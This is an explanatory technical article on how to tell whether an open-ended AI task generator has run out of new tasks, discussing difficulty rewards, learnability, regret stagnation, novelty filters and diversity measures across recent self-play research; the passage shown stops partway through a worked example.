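# How to tell whether an open-ended task generator has run out of new tasks

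## What it means for a task generator to run out

An open-ended task generator is an AI system that keeps inventing tasks for another AI system to attempt. Some developers use one to supply a model with training problems that stay challenging as it improves. Others use one to find out what a finished model can do. In Automated Capability Discovery, for example, one language model invents tests for another. Models now solve problems faster than people can write them, but a generator could in principle keep producing new ones for as long as someone pays for the computing. In practice, after a while, the tasks tend to stop getting harder or fewer of them are new. Whoever runs the system then has to work out whether it has used up the possible tasks or something else has failed.

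### The loop

Suppose a developer uses a language model, the generator, to write arithmetic word problems. It produces a problem about two trains that leave different cities and meet. A second model, the solver, gets the problem right in six of ten attempts, which suggests that it is neither too easy nor too hard. A novelty filter then compares the problem with the archive, which stores every problem accepted so far. The archive already holds a problem about two ships with the same structure, so the filter rejects the new one. The generator next proposes a problem with three trains, one of which breaks down for an hour. Nothing in the archive is similar, so the filter accepts the problem and adds it to the archive. The generator's next prompt includes a few archived problems as examples, and the cycle repeats. The discovery rate is the share of recent proposals that the filter accepts.

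In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) describe AC/DC, a full-scale version of this loop that they built at the company Sakana AI. Its generator is a large language model that stays fixed. Each prompt contains a parent task, three other tasks picked at random, and an instruction to write a harder, easier or novel task, depending on the parent's pass rate among the current solvers. Before testing a proposed task, AC/DC looks up the three most similar archived tasks, and another language model judges whether the proposal differs enough from them. The generator must then solve its own task, which exposes faulty scoring code, and AC/DC discards tasks that no solver can pass. The solvers also change, because AC/DC breeds a population of them by merging the weights (the learned numbers) of existing models.

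In one run, Dai and colleagues allowed only two instructions, "harder" and "novel". Harder tasks predominated for most of the run, but at generation 45 the system added 71 tasks, 23 of them harder versions and 48 novel. The diversity score for the whole archive was still rising, but by less with each update. Dai and colleagues concluded that the solvers had reached their limit and that the generator had shifted to making different tasks instead of harder ones, since it had added about as many tasks as in earlier generations. Someone who looked only at difficulty, or only at the diversity score, could conclude instead that the generator had nearly run out of new tasks. Dai and colleagues may well be right, but the counts alone are not enough to establish it.

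### Five explanations for one plateau

At least five different things can bend the curve of new or harder tasks.

- The task space is exhausted. The task space is the set of all tasks that the chosen format can express, and saturation means that no meaningfully new ones remain in it, as judged by a stated measure. An early generator of obstacle courses for simulated walkers stalled this way, according to *Enhanced POET* (2020), because a few hand-picked parameters described every course it could build.
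- The generator has narrowed. New tasks remain, but the generator's reach, meaning the part of the task space that it produces with noticeable probability, has shrunk. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, saw this early in training runs that rewarded a generator for mathematics problems of the right difficulty: it settled on a small set of templates that satisfied the reward.
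- The solver has reached a capability limit, a difficulty beyond which it fails and further training or attempts do not help. If the system discards tasks that no solver passes, harder proposals stop surviving and only variety is left to explore. The result is a novelty-seeking phase, in which new tasks differ in kind while their difficulty stays level.
- Harder tasks take longer. Each accepted task costs more computation than the one before, so fewer arrive per day or per dollar although the supply is intact; *Enhanced POET* gives this as the reason for a slight slowdown in its own runs.
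- The measure has reached its ceiling. A checklist of a hundred topics cannot register the hundred-and-first, and a similarity score may barely move when new tasks share the phrasing of old ones but call for different reasoning. The tasks keep changing and the curve goes flat anyway.

A generator whose range of tasks was always narrow is hard to distinguish, even in principle, from one whose range shrank during training. On a chart, the two can look much the same, because early tasks count as new while the archive is nearly empty and repeats appear later. A range can be narrow without any training to shrink it. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, notes that a language model given only a generic instruction to produce diverse tasks concentrates on a few likely patterns. To counter this, it adds a randomly drawn specification to each prompt, covering the domain, the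 kind of interaction, the number of tools and the number of correct tool calls. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) also reports repeated tasks from an agent that had to set its own goals, and attributes the problem to training that prepares models for one well-defined problem at a time.

Difficulty also has more than one dimension, so the generator need not have reached a capability limit when one of them levels off. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026) describes a generator that elaborates research questions over many rounds, with a graph of dependent steps behind each question. The depth of that graph grew from 2.5 to 5.2 over the first five rounds and then rose slowly towards 7, while the number of nodes went on growing, from 15.3 to 25.2. The scores of the models that attempted the questions kept falling overall, so the questions were still getting harder, mostly by getting broader.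 Someone tracking only depth would have seen progress slow sharply after round five.

Measures can also err in the other direction and show variety where there is little, which *R-Diverse* (2026) calls the diversity illusion. If a system checks for repetition only within the current batch, and only by comparing wording, it misses questions repeated from earlier batches and questions that test the same reasoning skill in new words. Its discovery rate can then stay high for a long time even if few of the tasks are substantially new.

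### Novelty and learnability

All five explanations lean on the word "new", and a task is new only relative to some record of earlier tasks and some way of comparing them. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, build this dependence into a formal definition of open-endedness. A system $S$ produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \dots$, which can be tasks, designs, game strategies or anything else. An observer $O$ who has seen everything up to time $t$ holds a statistical model $\hat{X}_t$ that predicts any later artifact $X_T$. A loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how far the prediction misses, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over whatever randomness the artifacts contain. The system displays novelty if

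$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and pick any future artifact, and some still later artifact will be harder to predict. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Here the artifact stays fixed while the observer's history grows, and a longer history must always improve the prediction. A system is open-ended for that observer if and only if it meets both conditions.

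Two examples of a noisy television show why Hughes and colleagues require both novelty and learnability. The first television shows uniform random noise. An observer can learn it, since the observer's model gets closer to the uniform distribution as it sees more frames. Suppose each pixel takes one of 256 grey levels with equal probability, and loss is measured in bits. The best possible prediction has a loss of $\log_2 256 = 8$ bits per pixel. Once the observer's model has converged, its loss is 8 bits per pixel on the next frame and on a frame a year later. No later frame is less predictable than an earlier one, so novelty fails, even though the screen practically never shows the same picture twice.

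The second television occasionally switches to a new channel, each with its own arbitrary distribution. Every switch may surprise the observer, so the output can be novel. But the earlier channels carry no information about the next one, so an observer who has watched fifty channels predicts the fifty-first no better than an observer who has watched one. Learnability fails because the loss does not fall as the history grows.

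A task generator that only swaps the names and numbers in a single word problem would pass a filter for exact duplicates more or less forever. One that asks for entries in random look-up tables the solver has never seen also keeps producing different tasks, but practice on old tables does not help with the next.

The definition makes open-endedness a relation between a system and an observer, so the same system can run out for one observer but not for another. Hughes and colleagues use the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. An oracle that already knew the perfect strategy would find nothing novel in any version of the program. An average player would find novelty early on but would eventually stop learning, because the program's style had become too strange to imitate. The observer's loss function also determines which features of an artifact matter, and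 Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix that function before knowing anything about the system. Someone running a task generator in effect chooses an observer when they choose a novelty filter or a diversity score.

Both formulas range over an endless future, but every real run ends. Hughes and colleagues therefore give the observer a time horizon $\tau$. A system is finitely open-ended with horizon $\tau$ if it is open-ended for $t, T < \tau$, and infinitely open-ended if it remains so however large $\tau$ becomes. They illustrate this with a person who reads ever more complex Wikipedia articles. If the subject is elliptic-curve cryptography alone, novelty ends when the reader has understood every article. If the subject is the whole encyclopedia, the reader starts forgetting earlier articles before finishing the rest. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle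 with an article on the chain rule, so learnability fails while many unread articles remain.

The definition is incomplete for practical use because it sets no minimum rate. Novelty requires only that something more surprising eventually appears. A generator whose surprises grow steadily rarer can still qualify, and a flat stretch in a finite record does not rule it out. A checkable claim of saturation has to specify both a measure and a horizon.

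### A plateau with two causes

Hughes and colleagues' example of finite open-endedness is AdA (Adaptive Agent), which the Adaptive Agents Team at DeepMind presented in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). AdA is a neural network that learns by trial and error in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world. Each task combines a landscape, a goal and a set of rules about objects, some of them hidden from the agent. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. The format allows more than $10^{40}$ tasks, and the team drew a pool of 25 billion in advance. The generator combines a random sampler with a curriculum that selects the tasks from which the agent still seems to have the most to learn, and it uses no language model.

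When Hughes and colleagues apply their definition to AdA, the artifacts are successive snapshots of the agent, and the observer is a person who tries to predict what the agent will be able to do. They put AdA's horizon at about one month of training, after which they think novelty starts to level off because the task space is not rich enough and the network is not large enough. They add that with ten times the computing power, AdA would "almost certainly" no longer be open-ended.

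The AdA experiments suggest that both limits matter. Scores on held-out tasks rose as the team enlarged the main part of the network from 6 million to 265 million parameters. They also rose when the pool of training tasks grew from 200 million to 25 billion, and the larger of two networks gained more from the bigger pool. In another comparison, the team kept the same kinds of goals and rules but set every task in a single empty room. There, networks above 42 million parameters did worse than smaller ones, whereas with 4,000 different worlds the gains continued to at least 75 million. A stronger solver seems to help only if the tasks offer it more to learn. The team points out that agents in the two conditions began by imitating different teacher networks, so the comparison is not clean. All these results are test scores after a set amount of training, which are only indirect evidence about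 a plateau in novelty.

The plateau is less certain than the summary by Hughes and colleagues suggests. The AdA team wrote that after four weeks of training the agent "had not reached convergence", and saw this as an advantage of open-ended learning. Improvement had slowed in the experiments on network size, but this does not show that it had stopped.

The pool cannot have literally run out of tasks either. The single-agent run lasted 100 billion steps and one trial takes at least 75, so the agent can have trained on no more than about 1.3 billion trials, while the pool held 25 billion tasks. If the task space held AdA back, further tasks must have been too similar to earlier ones for the agent to learn anything new from them, which a count of unused tasks would not have shown.

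### What depends on the answer

The right response to a plateau depends on its cause. If the task space is exhausted, stopping makes sense unless a richer format is available. If the generator has narrowed, it needs a different prompt, reward or underlying model. If the plateau reflects a capability limit, the money should go to strengthening the solver. If harder tasks merely take longer, the run needs more time and a larger budget. If the measure has hit its ceiling, only the measure needs fixing.

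Misjudging whether a generator has run out of tasks can lead to worse agents. In the empty-room result, a developer who enlarged the network without enriching the tasks would have used more compute and ended up with a worse agent. Stopping too early can also hurt performance. Dai and colleagues tried to estimate how much worse AC/DC would have done with a fixed set of tasks. They picked a team of eight solvers from generation 5, just before the first update to the tasks. Counting a question as correct if any member answered it correctly, that team scored 64.3% on average across the benchmarks, compared with 67.9% for a team from the full run. The later team also came from many more generations of breeding, so the difference may overstate what the new tasks contributed.

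An evaluator who uses a generator to search for a model's abilities instead wants to know whether the search is complete. When the search stops finding new abilities, the record looks the same whether the model has no others or the generator has stopped proposing the tasks that would reveal them. Even a search that keeps finding new things can miss whole regions. Hughes and colleagues write that novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage". AlphaZero's method of self-play produced superhuman Go, but they recount that researchers later found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

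## What the difficulty signal does when the solver reaches its limit

Most systems that train a solver on generated tasks measure a task's difficulty by counting how often the solver succeeds over several attempts. They use this count to set the generator's reward or to decide whether to keep the task. When the solver stops improving, the reward therefore stops favouring harder tasks, whether or not harder tasks exist.

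### Rewards for suitable difficulty

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start from two copies of one language model. The generator writes mathematics questions and the solver answers each of them ten times. There is no answer key, so R-Zero treats the solver's most frequent answer as correct and computes $s$, the share of attempts that gave it. In the form that *R-Diverse* uses, the difficulty reward is

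$$\min(s,\,1-s),$$

which is highest, at 0.5, when half the attempts agree. (Huang and colleagues write it as $1-2|s-\tfrac12|$, which is exactly twice as large.) R-Zero then subtracts a repetition penalty. It groups the questions in a batch by overlap in wording, and each question loses an amount equal to its group's share of the batch. Before the solver trains, R-Zero also discards every question on which fewer than three or more than seven of the ten answers agree.

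When the system can check answers, it can use the true solve rate $p$. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) trains agents to navigate simulated mazes and rooms, and scores each level by its learnability, $p(1-p)$. The first factor is the chance that the agent succeeds and so has a success to learn from, and the second is the room left for improvement. The method tries the agent on thousands of random levels and trains it on the highest-scoring ones. Levels that the agent always or never solves score zero, which gives the usual criterion that a task should be neither too easy nor too hard.

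Some difficulty signals favour solve rates below one half. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues give the generator no reward for a task that the solver always or never solves, and a reward of $1-p$ otherwise, where $p$ is the solve rate. They describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but a task solved once in eight attempts gets 0.875 and a task solved four times gets only 0.5. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), Wolf, Watts and colleagues count a task as useful if the solver passes it one, two or three times in eight.

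### A worked example of the shift

The following toy model is an invented illustration and comes from none of these papers. Give each task a difficulty $d$ and the solver an ability $a$, and let the solve rate be

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,d-a}}.$$

Suppose the reward is $\min(p,1-p)$ minus a repetition penalty. At $a=0$, tasks with $d=0$ get the highest reward, and a task at $d=2$ gets only 0.12. As training raises $a$ from 0 to 2, the difficulty that gets the highest reward rises with it, and the reward for the same task at $d=2$ rises to 0.50. A log of this period would show the generator producing steadily harder tasks.

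Now suppose $a$ stops rising at 2. Every task at $d=2$ earns 0.50, however many the generator has already written, and these tasks differ only in their repetition penalty. A task at $d=3$ has a solve rate of 0.27 and earns 0.27, so it is worth proposing only if its repetition penalty is more than 0.23 lower than that of the alternative at $d=2$. On R-Zero's own scale the gap is 0.46, so the alternative would have to belong to a group that takes up 46 percentage points more of the batch. A generator that already writes varied questions at $d=2$ will not have a group that large, so it does best by staying at that difficulty and varying everything else.

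The reward alone therefore produces the novelty-seeking phase. The generator needs no information about the solver's limit, and the phase occurs regardless of how many tasks exist at $d=3$ and above.

R-Zero trains with Group Relative Policy Optimization, which strengthens the effect by rescaling rewards within each group of proposals according to their spread. When the difficulty scores tie, even a small difference in repetition becomes the whole training signal. Sampling noise weakens the effect. If the system estimates $p$ from ten attempts, the estimate for a task with a true rate of one half is often off by 0.1 or more, and the average gap between $d=2$ and $d=3$ shrinks from 0.23 to about 0.11.

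Other rewards also produce a plateau, but at a different height. The table gives the average reward in the toy model with $a=2$.

| Reward | Task at $d=2$ | Task at $d=3$ | Best-paid difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(p,1-p)$, exact rate | 0.50 | 0.27 | 2.0 |
| $p(1-p)$, exact rate | 0.25 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| $1-p$, or 0 if all or none succeed; eight attempts | 0.50 | 0.65 | 3.1 |
| 1 if one to three of eight succeed, otherwise 0 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 3.2 |

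In each row the best-paid difficulty sits at a fixed distance from the solver's ability, so it stops when the ability stops.

The shift towards variety depends on the repetition penalty. Without one, the reward doesn't distinguish between tasks at $d=2$, and the generator may simply repeat whichever template first earned the full reward, as Dineen and colleagues saw. A capability limit can therefore lead to sideways exploration or to generator narrowing, depending on how the system rewards novelty.

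AC/DC has no such reward, but it discards tasks that no solver passes, which has a similar effect. A capability limit could therefore have produced the mix of tasks that Dai and colleagues saw at generation 45.

### Why difficulty needs a fixed reference

The solve rate measures how hard a task is relative to the current solver's ability. In the toy model, $p$ is 0.5 when difficulty $d$ and ability $a$ are both 0, and also when both are 2. A chart of solve rates would therefore stay flat while tasks got harder and after they stopped getting harder.

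A rising solve rate suggests that the generator cannot keep up with the solver. For example, if the generator gets stuck at $d=2$ while the solver improves to $a=4$, the solve rate climbs to 0.88. But a rate that stays near the target is consistent with both healthy progress and a solver that has stopped improving.

A reference solver, meaning a fixed model that attempts tasks generated at different times, separates those two cases. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from the generator after each of the first three rounds and marked the answers against those of GPT-4o, a stronger model that they assumed was always right. The solver that each version of the generator had trained against scored 48%, 53% and 45% on that version's questions, close to the target of one half. The solver from the end of the first round, held fixed, scored 59%, 53% and 47% on the same three sets. Huang and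 colleagues conclude that the questions became harder.

The questions probably did get harder, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The fixed solver had just trained on questions from the first version of the generator, so practice may account for part of its 59% score. The original base model, which had trained on none of the questions, scored 48%, 52.5% and 44% on the three sets. With 200 questions in a set, the standard error of each score is about 3.5 percentage points, so those three scores are hardly distinguishable from no change. Mistakes by GPT-4o on harder questions would also lower every solver's score.

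A good reference solver should therefore not have trained on the generator's output, and it must be strong enough to solve a measurable share of the questions. In the toy model, a reference with $a=0$ solves about one question in 150 at $d=5$, so its score on a set of 200 could not be used to distinguish $d=5$ from $d=6$. A long run needs several fixed models of different strength as references.

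Training the current solver on old questions can make its scores even more misleading. *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains agents to answer questions with a search engine, describes a failed variant that penalized the generator too heavily. The generator stopped writing valid questions, but the solver's reward rose because the solver was overfitting to a pool of stored questions.

### What a solve rate of zero can mean

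A task that the solver never passes may be invalid (for example, because its scoring code is broken), well formed but impossible, or sound and something the solver could learn to solve later. All three give a measured solve rate of $p=0$. Chance can also produce this result, since a solver with a true solve rate of 5% on a task will fail all of eight attempts about two-thirds of the time.

An external check can remove many of the invalid tasks. Absolute Zero uses programming puzzles and runs each proposed program first to confirm that it works and record its output. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of check to optimization problems, such as scheduling under constraints. The generator writes a description in words, a mathematical formulation and code, and conventional optimization software confirms that the formulation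 has a finite best solution. A formulation that fails this test gets no reward. But the solver receives only the description, so a sound formulation with a misleading description can still score zero.

Even after this check, Jiang and colleagues discard every problem with a solve rate of 0 or 1, because neither gives a usable training signal. They sort the rest by solve rate into hard (up to 0.25), medium (up to 0.75) and easy. After each round of training, they update the labels of the stored problems that the solver has practised on, so a problem can move from hard to easy as the solver improves. A problem discarded at zero is never tested again, so the record cannot show whether it was impossible or just too hard for the solver at the time.

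Their generator's reward partly avoids the issue because it depends on the structure of a problem: how many variables matter, how many constraints have an effect, and how tightly shared variables tie the constraints together. The system adjusts its structural target to match problems that are of medium difficulty for the current solver. In their experiments, this reward worked better than one based on solve rates. Logging these counts over time would give a scale that needs no solver, although a problem with more constraints is not always harder.

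R-Zero has a different problem, because its $s$ measures agreement, not correctness. A question looks easy if the solver gives the same wrong answer ten times, and hard if it is ambiguous and the answers scatter. The filter on agreement removes some of these cases, but the share of majority answers that matched GPT-4o's fell from 79% in the first set to 63% in the third, so more than a third of the answers the solver was then learning from were apparently wrong. Tasks without a checkable answer, such as essays, lack even this agreement signal. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) calls difficulty ill-defined for such tasks and warns that a generator may swing between trivial tasks and ones that are far too hard.

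### Tasks that stay difficult and teach nothing

A middling solve rate can be just as misleading as a zero. The best-studied case comes from unsupervised environment design, in which a generator builds levels for an agent and tries to maximize the agent's regret:

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)=U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta)-U_\theta(\pi).$$

Here $\theta$ is a level, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best possible policy for that level, and $U_\theta$ is the expected score. Regret is appealing because it should rule out both mastered levels, where the agent already matches the best policy, and impossible levels, where even the best policy does badly.

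Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show how this goes wrong with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other. Reaching the goal scores 1 and choosing the wrong end scores −1. The agent can only guess, so it averages 0. A policy made for one of the two mazes would score 1 there, so the regret is 1 and training cannot reduce it. The highest possible score in an ordinary maze is 0.9, which caps its regret at 0.9. A generator that maximizes regret therefore ends up proposing only the two T-mazes, even though the agent could still learn to solve ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

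They reproduced it in several small worlds. In one, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. The correct lever was visible on some levels and hidden on others, where the stakes were ten times as high. A standard method that picked levels by their exact regret trained almost entirely on the hidden-answer levels. The resulting agent solved about one in 64 of those, the same as guessing, and also failed on levels where the answer was visible. Their own method, ReMiDi, trains on the highest-regret levels first, then bars any level that the agent cannot tell apart from those, and moves on to the rest. Its agent solved every level with a visible answer but did no better than guessing on the hidden-answer levels, where nothing better is possible.

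Beukman and colleagues built these worlds to contain irreducible regret, and they say such regret has not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks. One reason is that practical systems cannot compute regret, so they use rough estimates. But when Rutherford and colleagues tested the two most common estimates on 2,500 navigation levels, one did not correlate with learnability and the other correlated only weakly. Systems that rely on these estimates waste much of their training on levels the agent has already mastered.

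Scoring by solve rate does not fix the T-maze problem. An agent that guesses reaches the goal half the time, so $p=0.5$, and the T-mazes earn the highest possible score under both $p(1-p)$ and $\min(p,1-p)$. For a language model, a question with two equally natural readings could also score this high. The log of a run dominated by such tasks would show steady difficulty and shrinking variety, much as if the task space were exhausted, even though plenty of learnable tasks remained.

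### Measuring learning progress

Several recent papers object to solve-rate rewards on similar grounds. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) builds on R-Zero to train a model that uses image tools. It calls the solver's uncertainty "an indirect and often unreliable proxy" for what the model can learn about using tools. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards questions that several solvers disagree on instead of questions that one solver is unsure about, although an ambiguous question could presumably split several solvers too.

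Learning progress, which is how much the solver improves after training on a task, is a more direct measure. At the plateau in the toy model, every task at $d=2$ still earns the full difficulty reward of 0.50, but learning progress is zero because $a$ no longer changes. It is also zero on the T-mazes. Among tasks with a solve rate of zero, learning progress can separate some hard tasks from broken ones, since training on related tasks may make only the hard ones solvable. A fall in learning progress does not prove that the solver has reached a capability limit, because wrong answer labels or a badly tuned training method would also stop it from improving.

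Training a solver on proposed tasks is the obvious way to measure how much it learns from them, but this takes a lot of compute. A method called SOAR trains a copy of the solver on each group of proposed tasks and rewards the generator by the copy's gain on a separate set of reference problems. When *CompassPlay* (2026) reimplemented SOAR, each step of the main loop needed 16 such training runs, and 256 proposals received only two to four distinct reward values among them.

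CompassPlay replaces the training runs with an estimate. Let $g$ be the gradient of the solver's loss on a proposed task, meaning the direction in which training on that task would push the solver's weights, and let $g_{\text{ref}}$ be the gradient on the reference problems. A small training step of size $\eta$ along $g$ lowers the reference loss by about

$$\eta\,\langle g,\,g_{\text{ref}}\rangle,$$

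so tasks whose gradient points the same way as $g_{\text{ref}}$ should help most. CompassPlay uses the cosine of the angle between the two, because the product above also grows when $g$ is merely large.

A test on programming tasks compared this reward with Absolute Zero's $1-p$ in otherwise identical systems. CompassPlay scored 1.5 percentage points higher on programming benchmarks (58.4% against 56.9%) and 2.7 points higher on mathematics. Over three repeats, the programming result was fairly stable, but the mathematics scores varied by almost 3 points, so that gain is less certain. The results support the claim that tasks with equal solve rates can differ in training value. However, CompassPlay only scores tasks that the solver passes at least once, so it does not help with tasks that the solver never passes.

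Rewarding learning progress can also narrow the range of tasks a generator produces. In a second experiment, on formal proofs, the generator could see its reference theorem, and the easiest way to match the gradient was to copy that theorem. By iteration 75, 96% of its eligible proposals were near-copies, compared with less than 1% from iteration 40 onwards under a plain difficulty reward. Multiplying the reward by a novelty factor suppressed the copying.

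### Predicting difficulty from a model's activations

Running the solver on every proposal is slow, especially in software engineering, where one attempt can take tens of minutes. Wolf and colleagues replace these runs with a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a frozen copy of the generator, taken before the generator is trained. The probe predicts whether the solver would pass a task in one to three of eight attempts. To train the probe, they first run the solver on a large stock of generated tasks. After that, the probe supplies the generator's reward, and the solver isn't run again until the final evaluation.

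The share of generated tasks in the target range roughly doubled. For programming puzzles, it rose from 10.1% to 20.0% with a 3-billion-parameter solver and from 5.3% to 12.6% with a 7-billion-parameter solver. For planting bugs in real software projects that the generator had not trained on, it rose from 9.8% to 19.6%, where the target range was one or two passes in three attempts. With the smaller solver on programming puzzles, the method used about 22,600 solver attempts. Training the generator on live solve rates used about 53,700 attempts and reached only 14.0%.

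These gains came from probes that predicted fairly poorly, with balanced accuracy between 0.59 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. The generator's tasks also became less varied. With the smaller solver, the share of programming puzzles about sorting, the most common topic, rose from 32% to about 74%. Rewarding each task by the lower of two probes' scores reduced that share only to 69%, and cut the share of tasks in the target range to 17.3%.

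This experiment is only a partial test of the toy model because the solver stayed fixed throughout. The solver could not improve, and the main reward had no term for novelty. Under these conditions, the generator moved to the rewarded difficulty and became less varied, as the model allows. Quirks of the probe may explain part of the narrowing, since a generator can find a topic that the probe overrates. If the solver improved during a run, the probe would still predict the earlier solver's results. Wolf and colleagues leave that case to future work.

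### Runs that track difficulty and variety separately

Detecting a shift from harder tasks to merely different ones requires recording difficulty and diversity separately. *Search Self-play* does this during training and finds that questions became harder while topics stayed diverse. *OpenSIR* (2025) also reports solve rates and diversity separately. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) records rising difficulty, but it builds its questions from a graph of linked facts. The graph limits how hard the questions can get, and that limit could cause a plateau in difficulty.

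Neither these studies nor AC/DC isolates a capability limit as the cause of a shift from harder tasks to different ones. Zhao and colleagues come close in Absolute Zero, which used the same method to train models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The smallest seemed to level off on benchmarks similar to its training tasks, while the other two kept improving beyond 200 steps. All three used the same puzzle format, so the larger models' progress shows that the format had not run out of useful tasks. But in Absolute Zero the same model generates and solves the tasks, so the smallest solver also had the smallest generator, and either could have reached its limit.

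## How a system decides that a task is new

When a generator's tasks stay at the same difficulty, the rule for deciding which tasks are new determines whether it is exploring or repeating itself. Some systems compare the text of the tasks, some compare how solvers perform on them, and some compare the skills the tasks require. Any of these measures can level off while new tasks remain.

### Comparing text

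A text measure scores how alike two task descriptions are. The simplest ones count shared words or short runs of words. R-Zero's repetition penalty uses one of these, BLEU, which comes from machine translation. Others use an encoder, a neural network that turns each description into a long vector (an embedding). Descriptions with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and the cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. The novelty filter finds the archived task most similar to the proposal (its nearest neighbour) and rejects the proposal if their similarity exceeds a threshold.

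In practice, filters often combine several such rules. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task generator for agents that operate desktop and web applications. Its filter flags an instruction if its cosine similarity to an earlier one reaches 0.85, and rejects it if it shares more than half of its four-token sequences with an earlier one. It also allows each sentence template at most three uses per application. Failed proposals go back to the generator with an instruction to diversify.

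*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) sets its threshold at 0.90 and compares each exam question, together with its correct answer, to every question kept so far. The number of questions such a filter keeps can depend on the order in which they arrive. Suppose question B is close to both A and C, but A and C are not close to each other. The filter keeps A and C if A arrives first, but only B if B arrives first.

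The threshold matters more. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) used five thresholds to remove near-duplicates from a pool of 10,240 mathematics and programming tasks.

| Minimum cosine distance | Tasks counted as distinct | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9,820 | 96% |
| 0.10 | 9,310 | 91% |
| 0.15 | 8,460 | 83% |
| 0.20 | 7,210 | 70% |
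| 0.30 | 5,380 | 53% |

If a generator had produced this pool, its overall discovery rate would have been 96% or 53%, depending on one setting. Changing the encoder mattered much less. At a distance of 0.15, a second encoder left 8,310 tasks instead of 8,460.

The threshold also hardly mattered for He and colleagues' own question, which was how fast an agent improves as the number of distinct tasks grows. Their fitted exponent only moved between 0.245 and 0.272. But the threshold does matter for judging whether the supply of tasks has run out, because that depends on the number of distinct tasks, which fell by 45%.

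He and colleagues also checked the rule against human judgement by asking three annotators whether the two tasks in each of 500 pairs required materially different skills or patterns of tool use. The embedding rule agreed with the majority on 80.4% of pairs, with 11.2% false merges (different tasks treated as one). A rule that compared only the skeleton of a reference solution (which tools it calls, with what types of argument) agreed on 87.2%. This rule counted 6,120 distinct tasks in the pool, compared with the embedding rule's 8,460 at the default threshold. The pairs came from all ranges of embedding distance, so these error rates may not hold for the pool as a whole.

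A fixed threshold also limits how many tasks the archive can hold. If embeddings had only two dimensions, every task would be a point on a circle. A minimum cosine distance of 0.15 corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees, so at most 11 tasks would fit. At a minimum distance of 0.05, 19 would fit. Real embeddings have many more dimensions and far more room, but tasks on one subject in one format may occupy only a small part of it. Once that part is full, the filter rejects every further task of that kind, including tasks that a person would call new.

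The circle also shows why novelty tends to fall even if the generator never changes. If the circle has a circumference of 1 and points land on it at random, a new point lands on average 0.045 from its nearest neighbour when 10 points are already there, and 0.005 when there are 100. A falling distance to the archive is therefore not evidence that the generator has narrowed.

Comparing tasks only within batches of equal size avoids this effect. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) follows a generator that makes command-line tasks harder over 15 rounds. The median similarity between a task and its nearest neighbour in the same round rose from 0.223 to 0.464. The paper concludes that the tasks did not collapse into copies, noting that the last round still drew on 218 of the 363 original seeds and that no seed supplied more than 0.77% of the tasks. That seems right, but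 the typical task became about twice as similar to its nearest neighbour. A filter with a threshold of 0.85 on the same scale would have missed this change, because 95% of tasks in the last round were still at or below 0.703.

Nearest neighbours give a limited picture of a whole collection. Take four tasks that form two pairs of exact copies, and compare them with four copies of a single task. Every task has a neighbour with similarity 1 in both collections. The Vendi score tells them apart. It takes the matrix of all similarities between $n$ tasks, divides it by $n$, finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and returns

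$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big),$$

which works as an effective number of distinct tasks. The two pairs score 2 and the four copies score 1. Jiang and colleagues used both kinds of measure to compare 300 of their self-play problems with 300 from an existing training set, and found the self-play problems more varied. But they computed similarity from words and word pairs, so the result covers wording alone.

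### Comparing how solvers perform

Some tasks have no text to compare. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), which generates obstacle courses for simulated walkers, measured novelty as the distance between the parameters that encode two courses, such as the roughness of the ground and the height of the stumps. That measure works only for courses those parameters can describe. *Enhanced POET* replaced it with the Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization (PATA-EC), which needs no description of the course. It is based on the idea that a course poses a new kind of challenge if it changes which agents do well.

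PATA-EC runs every current and archived agent on the course and records the scores. It clips the scores to a fixed range, since a very low score only indicates failure and a very high one only indicates that the agent has already mastered the course. It then replaces the scores with ranks, rescaled from −0.5 for the worst agent to 0.5 for the best. These numbers, one per agent, form the course's profile. The distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their profiles, and a course's novelty is its average distance to its five nearest neighbours among the current and archived courses.

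Suppose a system tests five agents and clips their scores to between 50 and 300. Agent E walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but lets it clear stumps.

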